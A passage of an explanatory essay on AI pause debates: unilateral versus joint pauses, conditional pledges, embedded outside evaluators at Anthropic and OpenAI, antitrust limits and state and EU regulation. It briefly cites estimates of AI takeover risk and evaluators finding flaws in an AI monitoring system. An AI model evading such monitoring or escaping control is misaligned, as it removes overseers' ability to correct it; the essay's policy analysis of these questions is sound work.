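It is less clear that the lead would pass to someone much more dangerous. If Anthropic stopped, its nearest rivals would be other American companies, which have also published safety policies. Amodei's warning about authoritarian states is a better argument against an American pause than against a pause by Anthropic alone. thezvi notes this ambiguity and thinks the American lead over China is more secure than Amodei suggests.

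ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* supports him on the second point. It estimates that Chinese developers are about six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans closely. Following helps them because they can learn from American models' answers, reuse methods that others have proven, and sometimes steal secrets.

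By these estimates, Chinese developers gain about seven months by following the Americans. If American companies all held back their new models for six more months, Chinese developers would have to wait six more months to learn from them, and the gap might hardly change. Limiting the chips that American companies use would shrink their lead. But each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If a step takes four times as much, giving up half the chips would set them back only half a step.

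These estimates concern a slowdown by the whole American industry. If only one company paused, Chinese developers could keep learning from the other American companies, but those companies would still be ahead of them. One company's pause would therefore not necessarily give China the lead, and the company that paused would lose ground mainly to its American rivals.

### Is it safer with a careful company in front?

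The rest of the argument depends on how much it matters who builds powerful AI first. One LessWrong commenter supposed that things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if the careful company builds it quickly, and a 60 per cent chance if anyone else does. On those odds, stopping alone seemed to him a bad bet.

A pause by a careful company may do less harm than the difference in safety between it and its rival suggests, because the careful company might not have won anyway. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80 per cent if the careful company finishes first and 60 per cent if its rival does. If the careful company has a 30 per cent chance of finishing first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 66 per cent. If a long pause cuts its chance of finishing first to 10 per cent, the overall chance falls to 62 per cent. That drop of four percentage points is much smaller than the 20-point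 difference between the companies.

A pause might also lead rivals or governments to agree on a joint slowdown. Suppose the chance of a good outcome after such an agreement is 85 per cent. The long pause is then worthwhile if it has more than about a 17 per cent chance of producing the agreement. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and a company that wants to continue can easily settle on numbers that favour continuing.

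Another of Amodei's reasons for wanting a careful company in front is his "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's good practices. He writes that customers and the media, as well as recruits, sometimes push them to do this. He thinks the race to the top works best when the careful company leads, because it then has more influence over the others. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that a company can still have some of this influence from behind. thezvi takes this as an argument against racing for first place, since a company could slow down and keep part of its influence.

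Amodei is more confident in the race to the top than the evidence supports. He does not name the practices or the companies that copied them, and rivals may already have been considering the same practices. A proper test would record which practices recruits mentioned, then check whether rivals adopted those sooner than similar practices that nobody mentioned.

Some cases fit his account. OpenAI strengthened the surveillance terms in its Pentagon contract after customers rushed to Claude and employees signed letters of support for Anthropic. When Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. But Zvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's first agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. OpenAI also presented the agreements as fulfilling a White House accord, so the government may deserve some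 of the credit.

A pause is much harder to spread through competition for recruits. Suppose a company would lose recruits worth 10 points by refusing to copy a practice. It will copy the practice if doing so sets it back 3 points, but not if it sets it back 50. Publishing a safety framework is probably a small enough loss to accept, and stopping work on better models is too large. Recruits can make a company more careful about how it races, but they would have to care a great deal about a pause to make it stop.

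### Scott Alexander against stopping alone

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, set off a larger argument in autumn 2026 with a post called *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". By the definition Zvi quotes, its supporters believe that a company worried about AI must stop even if it expects the race to continue without it. They also think its employees should quit, whether they work on making models more capable or safe, and that a worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress regardless of what other countries do.

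Alexander opposes a unilateral pause but wants a mutual one. An earlier dialogue, Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, has a supporter who keeps explaining that both America and China would stop training new models, and an opponent who keeps objecting that China would race ahead. Alexander calls the global pause Plan A. If the relevant governments cannot all agree to one, he would next have the companies most concerned about safety agree on a pause among themselves.

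One objection to SURA is that Plan A will probably fail, and that stopping while rivals continue would ruin the alternative, Plan C. In Plan C, as *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) describes it, the companies that take safety seriously build as large a lead as they can. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they pause together and concentrate on making one system safe. They release it at the last possible moment before less careful companies catch up.

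Plan C therefore also includes a pause, but a late one that depends on having a lead. A company that pauses early uses up its lead before the most dangerous stage. This is a stronger argument against pausing early than the claim that rivals will win, because it accounts for what the careful company would do with its lead.

Alexander thinks a really good version of Plan C would have a better than 90 per cent chance of working, though he puts the overall chance of doom at 25 per cent. Oliver Habryka, who was arguing with him, thought it was wild to expect anyone to solve the alignment problem with a lead of 6 to 12 months. If Habryka is right, saving the lead for a later pause achieves little, because that pause will be too short to solve the problem.

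### The replies to Alexander

Zvi agrees that people should prepare for the failure of a global pause, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that "someone else would build it otherwise" is not enough. He expects, though he is unsure, that reasonable forms of stopping would help on balance even if the global pause failed. People who leave a major AI company and explain why draw attention to the danger, and slower progress gives everyone more time. Zvi sees the remaining disagreement as largely about how much time a given action gains and how valuable that time is.

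Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that the reasoning behind Plan C is in practice the same as openly racing for American dominance. In both cases people decide that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good guys, so they must build it first. He prefers a rule that would make the world better if everyone followed it. Plan C fails that test because each company can believe that it is the careful one, and then every company races.

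Alexander answered that he too prefers bargains that benefit everybody, but that a failed bargain is no reason for the better side to surrender. He compared asking for a lone pause to asking Ukraine to stop fighting, or asking one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. In one of several comparisons in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) imagines that drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped one of these groups should reward the other.

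The comparisons differ in whether the better side's own actions are dangerous. Ukraine's army does not threaten to destroy Ukraine by accident, but an AI company that gives itself an 80 per cent chance of success accepts a 20 per cent chance of failure. Pace's militia is therefore the closer comparison for a company that might lose control of what it builds, while Alexander's war is closer if the main danger is that somebody less careful will build the same thing anyway.

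### A pause that can end

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that one leading company stop its frontier training runs, and possibly also its smaller experiments on making models more capable. Its staff would work on alignment and on improving products instead. If the pause did not lead others to pause, the company would resume training.

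This answers much of the objection about surrender. The company keeps its researchers, income and existing models. In the earlier example, suppose a short pause reduced the company's chance of finishing first only from 30 to 25 per cent. If nobody followed, the chance of a good outcome would fall by one percentage point. The pause would be worthwhile if it had at least a 5 per cent chance of leading to a joint slowdown, compared with 17 per cent for the long pause.

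Irving also wants the company to define the pause itself. It can then fit the definition to its existing teams and projects, which disrupts its other work less than a definition negotiated with competitors would. Over time it could adapt the definition to suit other companies and governments. The disadvantage, which troubled readers of Amodei's announcement, is that the more a definition depends on how one company organizes its work, the harder it is for rivals to tell whether that company has really stopped.

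A contributor to the older debate over *AI pause will likely backfire* argued that a pause by a single company or country is not credible without assurances and gives an advantage to the least responsible actors. A time limit reduces that advantage but leaves the credibility problem. It may also encourage rivals to wait out the pause. In a prisoner's dilemma, rivals who know that the pause will end in three months can keep racing until it does. In an assurance game, three months might be long enough to convince them that the company is serious, and they would then prefer to join.

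Irving argues that companies would not find it easier to promise a pause on condition that others pause too. To keep such a promise, a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, which companies seldom do. His own proposal has a similar difficulty once the company has paused, because it must then decide whether anyone has followed. A rival that delays one training run while continuing others could be cooperating or just behind schedule.

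The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has called for pausing first and negotiating afterwards. In Hoel's model of emission cuts, going first weakened a country's position in later talks because its rival already had the benefit of the cuts. An AI company would face the same problem if its pause were open-ended. If the pause were due to end soon, its rivals would have more to lose by dragging out the talks. Pausing first also keeps the company's own models from becoming more dangerous during the negotiations.

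In his lectures, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano, who is on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself, thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance they would need to stop later.

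His worry about stopping later is practical. He explains in Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that if a company built a very powerful model and then held it back for safety reasons, there is a good chance somebody would steal the model or the methods behind it. The late pause in Plan C would then fail even if the careful companies had kept their lead. A delay before pretraining avoids this danger because there is no model to steal yet. Anthropic's delay fits this reasoning, since the company wanted the time partly to protect the next model's weights. Whether six weeks is long enough depends on how much its security still needs to improve.

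A company that pauses alone avoids the legal trouble that a joint pause might bring. According to Holland & Knight, American courts could treat an agreement among AI companies to slow down as a restriction of output or innovation, which competition law may forbid. That is a problem for Alexander's second choice, in which the careful companies arrange a pause among themselves. If a company wants its rivals to join its pause, it may need the government's help before they can safely discuss terms.

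## Can a commitment be designed to survive rivals' refusal?

A company that will not pause alone can still promise to pause if its rivals do. The company gives up nothing while they refuse, but the promise has no effect until they agree. Other designs need fewer participants, bring in outsiders to check what a company is doing, or rely on a government to bind companies that never agreed.

### Pledges that need every rival

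Suppose each of the five firms in the earlier example can sign a pledge to be Safe if the other four are. If all five sign, each gets 5 points. If one refuses, the others are released from the pledge and the firm that refused gets 0. A firm therefore can't gain by free riding, because the others are no longer bound to be Safe once it refuses.

The weakness is that a single firm can block the commitment for all the others by refusing to sign. If each of five firms is 90 per cent likely to sign and they decide independently, the chance that all of them sign is 59 per cent. With ten firms, it is 35 per cent.

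Campaigners have asked AI companies to pledge to stop if their competitors do. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, asking Demis Hassabis to say that the company would halt its most capable models if the other leading companies did. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every company and country joined, and he said he thought so. In March Trazzi's campaign, Stop the AI Race, marched between the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI with a similar demand. Hassabis's answer was encouraging, but he was only speaking in an interview, and he did not define a pause or explain how Google would know that everyone else had stopped.

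Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a pause. Only one, the fear that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, depends on who joins. thezvi wants him to answer Scott Alexander's question of whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all the relevant parties joined, and suspects his answer is no. If so, a conditional pledge would not help, because Anthropic would prefer to continue even if every rival were willing to stop.

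Since 2018, OpenAI's charter has committed it to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that the charter does not define such a project or what counts as close. OpenAI can therefore decide that no rival qualifies. Anthropic's promise to match its rivals' protections is more specific, but it applies only if every close competitor can show that it has contained the risk.

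These pledges require nothing of a company until the condition is met, so signing one is weak evidence of what the company would give up. A chief executive who is sure that a rival will refuse can sign for the publicity, as some Senate candidates seem to have done with the People's Pledge. But even an insincere signature may be useful, because campaigners can show it to the next company, and the last company still refusing will find it harder to blame the others.

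### Pledges that need only some rivals

A pledge can instead take effect only once a minimum number have signed. In the five-firm example, suppose the minimum is three and exactly three firms sign. Each signatory gets 1 point. If one left, the pledge would lapse, the other two would go Fast, and the firm that left would get 0. Without the minimum, the other two would stay Safe and the firm that left would get 4.

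The two outsiders get 6 each. Either would get only 3 by becoming the fourth signatory, so the coalition stops growing. The five firms get 15 points in total, compared with 25 if all were Safe.

Every firm would also rather be an outsider than a signatory. If the firms decided at the same time without talking to each other, and all reasoned the same way, each would sign with a probability of about 31 per cent, and three or more would sign only about 18 per cent of the time. They could do better by agreeing beforehand which three should sign, but each would want the others to volunteer.

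No world government can make countries keep a treaty, so in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) the economist Scott Barrett looked for treaties that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. He found that when many countries share a problem, such a treaty can attract a large number of them only if full cooperation would achieve little more than they would achieve separately. That is discouraging for AI, since people who want a joint slowdown usually think it would achieve far more than separate action.

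The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, attracted far more members than this model predicts. It would take effect in 1989 only if at least 11 parties accounting for two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of them had ratified it. A country that ratified early therefore did not have to cut its consumption until most of the big consumers were also bound. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

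The minimum protected early members, but it does not explain why the rest followed. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and Barrett gave these restrictions much of the credit. In 1990 the members set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes, and China and India joined soon after. Chemical companies were developing those substitutes, which made the restrictions cheaper for everyone.

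A similar trade restriction could make joining the better choice in the five-firm example. If each outsider lost 4 points because the three signatories refused to deal with it, an outsider would get 2 points by staying out, instead of 6, and 3 by joining. After one joined, the last outsider would get 4 by staying out and 5 by joining. Any penalty above 3 points would be enough to make both join.

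An AI pledge modelled on the Montreal Protocol would probably need to require a minimum amount of computing power among its signatories, as well as a minimum number of companies, before it took effect. Otherwise twenty small developers could bring it into force without the largest ones joining. But companies keep much of their use of computing power secret, so they might disagree about whether they had reached the minimum. The signatories would also need to have something that outsiders wanted. A few of them sell cloud computing, which might give them some influence over small developers, but Google and Meta can train models in their own data centres.

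### Letting outsiders check

A company can let outsiders examine its work without its rivals' consent, so Amodei's September 2026 promise of embedded evaluators was a unilateral norm. According to Holland & Knight, he compared the idea to banking, where the government stations supervisors inside the largest firms. Sam Altman promised to match Amodei's commitment.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. The company gave six METR employees hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without prior approval, but Anthropic can remove some kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR may then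 say what kind of information was removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access for outside evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators at the middle level can publish without Anthropic's permission. Those at the lowest level, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish.

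OpenAI allowed much less in a pilot that summer, before Altman made his promise. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher for three weeks. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers on site and that their devices never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. The evaluators expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

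METR's review of Anthropic in autumn 2026, which was separate from the embedded team's work, better shows what access can achieve. From mid-August to late October, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff to measure how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and attributed most of it to AI.

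METR also checked what Anthropic had told the public and concluded that the company's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). In May, METR (2026) had found that the corresponding part of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. Anthropic invited METR back after that criticism, which suggests that the company was not looking only for praise.

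However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to say so, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

How much a check reassures a rival depends on how often a company could pass it while racing. In the earlier assurance game, a rival does best to restrain itself if it thinks the chance that the company will do the same is above one-third. Suppose the rival initially puts that chance at 20 per cent, and a company that is restraining itself always passes the check. If a racing company would pass only 10 per cent of the time, a pass raises the rival's estimate to 71 per cent, which is well above the threshold. The estimate rises only to 29 per cent if a racing company would pass 60 per cent of the time, so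 the rival keeps racing.

Verification does not restrain a rival that wants to race whatever the company does, as the United States showed when it kept testing nuclear weapons after the Soviet Union let in American seismologists. Embedded evaluators also cannot order a company to stop. METR found that Anthropic was speeding up in the same weeks that Amodei was calling for a slowdown, but this broke no rule because Anthropic had not promised to stay below any particular speed.

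### Agreeing on where to stop

OpenAI proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on such limits. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for shared measures of progress and for agreement on how much monitoring must improve before developers cross each threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, built on this eight days later by proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies could relax these limits as safety methods improved, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before crossing a threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

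OpenAI wrote that its September pause had come at "a real competitive cost", and argued that common standards would let a developer be cautious without falling behind. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit. OpenAI's proposal therefore lacks a stated sanction, which Crawford and Ostrom call an "or else".

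OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and better models score lower. A model that gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight each time has a perplexity of 8.

The scores are hard to compare because companies divide text into pieces, called tokens, in different ways. Suppose one company's model splits a passage into 1,000 tokens and has a perplexity of 16, while another's splits the same passage into 2,000 tokens and has a perplexity of 4. Both models give the whole passage the same probability, even though the second score looks much better, because the second model uses two tokens on average for each one of the first's, and 4 × 4 = 16. Companies could avoid this problem by measuring prediction per character on the same text. They would have to keep that text secret, since a model that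 has seen it in training will predict it too well.

Perplexity scores are also hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, as Pachocki acknowledges in a TechCrunch report cited in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

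If companies agreed to limit only perplexity, they could stop improving it and put their effort into reasoning, much as outside groups could move money from television to mail under the People's Pledge. Using several measures would make this harder but give the companies more to argue about. METR and Anthropic could not settle whether Anthropic had crossed one of its own thresholds, even though both had every reason to understand each other's figures.

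### Why an agreement may be illegal

Several of these designs require competitors to agree to hold something back, which could violate American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements, an approach known as the rule of reason, but they condemn some kinds, such as price fixing and naked restrictions of output, without considering their benefits.

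A joint pause could fall into the second group because each company promises to produce less, or later, than it otherwise would. A good motive might not make it lawful. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' society's rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was unsafe.

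The wording of a commitment also affects its legal risk. According to Holland & Knight, a court would view a joint promise to slow down very differently from a joint promise to fund safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second promise is safer in court, but it does not commit the companies to slowing down.

A company that decides by itself to pause has not made an agreement. Felstead applies this distinction to OpenAI's charter. A promise only to stop competing might count as unilateral, but OpenAI also promises to help the other project, which would presumably have to consent. By the same reasoning, a conditional promise published by one company alone is legally safer than a pledge negotiated and signed by several, although a court might infer an agreement if companies made matching promises after private talks. A group that also refused to deal with outsiders, as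 the Montreal Protocol's members did with certain chemicals, would run a further risk because competition law can forbid joint boycotts.

Congress could remove much of the antitrust uncertainty. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it can spare the partners triple damages. But it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow restrictions tied to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, if the process is transparent, limited in time and open to review. Those conditions would make it harder for companies to use safety as an excuse for keeping prices high.

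He also proposes an exemption for sharing information about AI risks, modelled on one that Congress gave companies for cyber threats in 2015. The exemption would help companies warn each other but would not by itself permit a pause.

The government could also act without Congress. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and could issue new ones that cover AI safety. Companies could ask the department to review a particular plan. Its approval would reassure them but would not stop a private plaintiff from suing. Amodei has written that some forms of coordination will need government mediation or waivers.

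### Rules for companies that never volunteered

A law that orders companies to slow down avoids this problem because companies can obey it without agreeing with each other. It also applies to companies that would never have signed a pledge. The laws now in force require much less than a slowdown.

California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is broadly similar but sets a reporting deadline of 72 hours.

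The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce their major risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that do not comply, and to restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

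California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, while the EU can fine these developers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, 3 per cent is $1.5 billion.

| Measure | What it requires | Does it bind a company that never volunteered? |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety policies | Whatever each company promises | No, unless a law requires the company to follow its policy |
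| Embedded evaluators | Access for outside researchers, on terms the company sets | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls and outside evaluation | No, and it is not legally enforceable against those that signed |
| California | A published framework that the company follows, and incident reports | Yes |
| New York, from January 2027 | A published framework and faster incident reports | Yes |
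| European Union | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | Yes, if it offers its model in the EU |
| Amodei's five principles | Assessments, audits, evaluators, a waiting period and thresholds | Not unless a government adopts them |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. Like the chemical industry's code after Bhopal, it has no penalty for companies that do little to follow it.

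California's law turns part of a voluntary promise into a legal duty. If a company's framework says it will stop under certain conditions, carrying on anyway could break the law. But the company writes the framework and can revise it if it publishes the change and its reasons, so it has a reason to promise less. Anthropic's separate framework for complying with this law, which critics call weaker than its main policy, is an example.

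### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay Amodei proposed a federal law with stronger requirements. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarizes them:

- Developers would assess the risks before training advanced models or using them internally.
- Independent experts would test the models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside the companies.
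- Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

The waiting period would be much stricter than the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself. In the earlier example, where a new model made research 20 per cent faster, a 90-day wait would lose 15 days of progress. Anthropic has less to fear from a legally required wait, though, because American rivals at the same level would have to wait too.

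Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas and companies still liable for harm caused by carelessness. A federal law could otherwise override stricter state rules, as the WADA Code overrode Britain's lifetime Olympic ban. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would leave states less freedom, because they could not regulate the specific safety functions that the federal law covered.

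Some critics say that rules like these favour established companies, because start-ups can less easily afford lawyers and auditors. A $5 million audit costs 1 per cent of revenue at a company that takes in $500 million, and 0.01 per cent at one that takes in $50 billion. Amodei replies that the laws in California and New York apply many of their requirements only to companies with revenue above $500 million. But according to Lawfare, start-ups say the exemptions do not free them from higher compliance burdens.

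The objection applies more strongly to audits and paperwork than to the waiting period or the thresholds, which would hold back the companies with the most capable models first and give others time to catch up. Exempting small companies would also let a developer with little revenue but a very dangerous model avoid the duty to publish a safety framework, and a careful company could still point to that developer as a reason to relax its own precautions.

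Other critics think the proposal is too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. thezvi supports much of Amodei's plan but doubts that required risk reports would constrain a company determined to game them. He asks who would audit the reports and decide whether they were good enough. He also thinks Anthropic, like OpenAI, has not given its evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property. A law would have to overcome the same reluctance in companies that have never offered any access.

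Congress may soon consider such a law. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and their leaders have supported calls for AI legislation, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.
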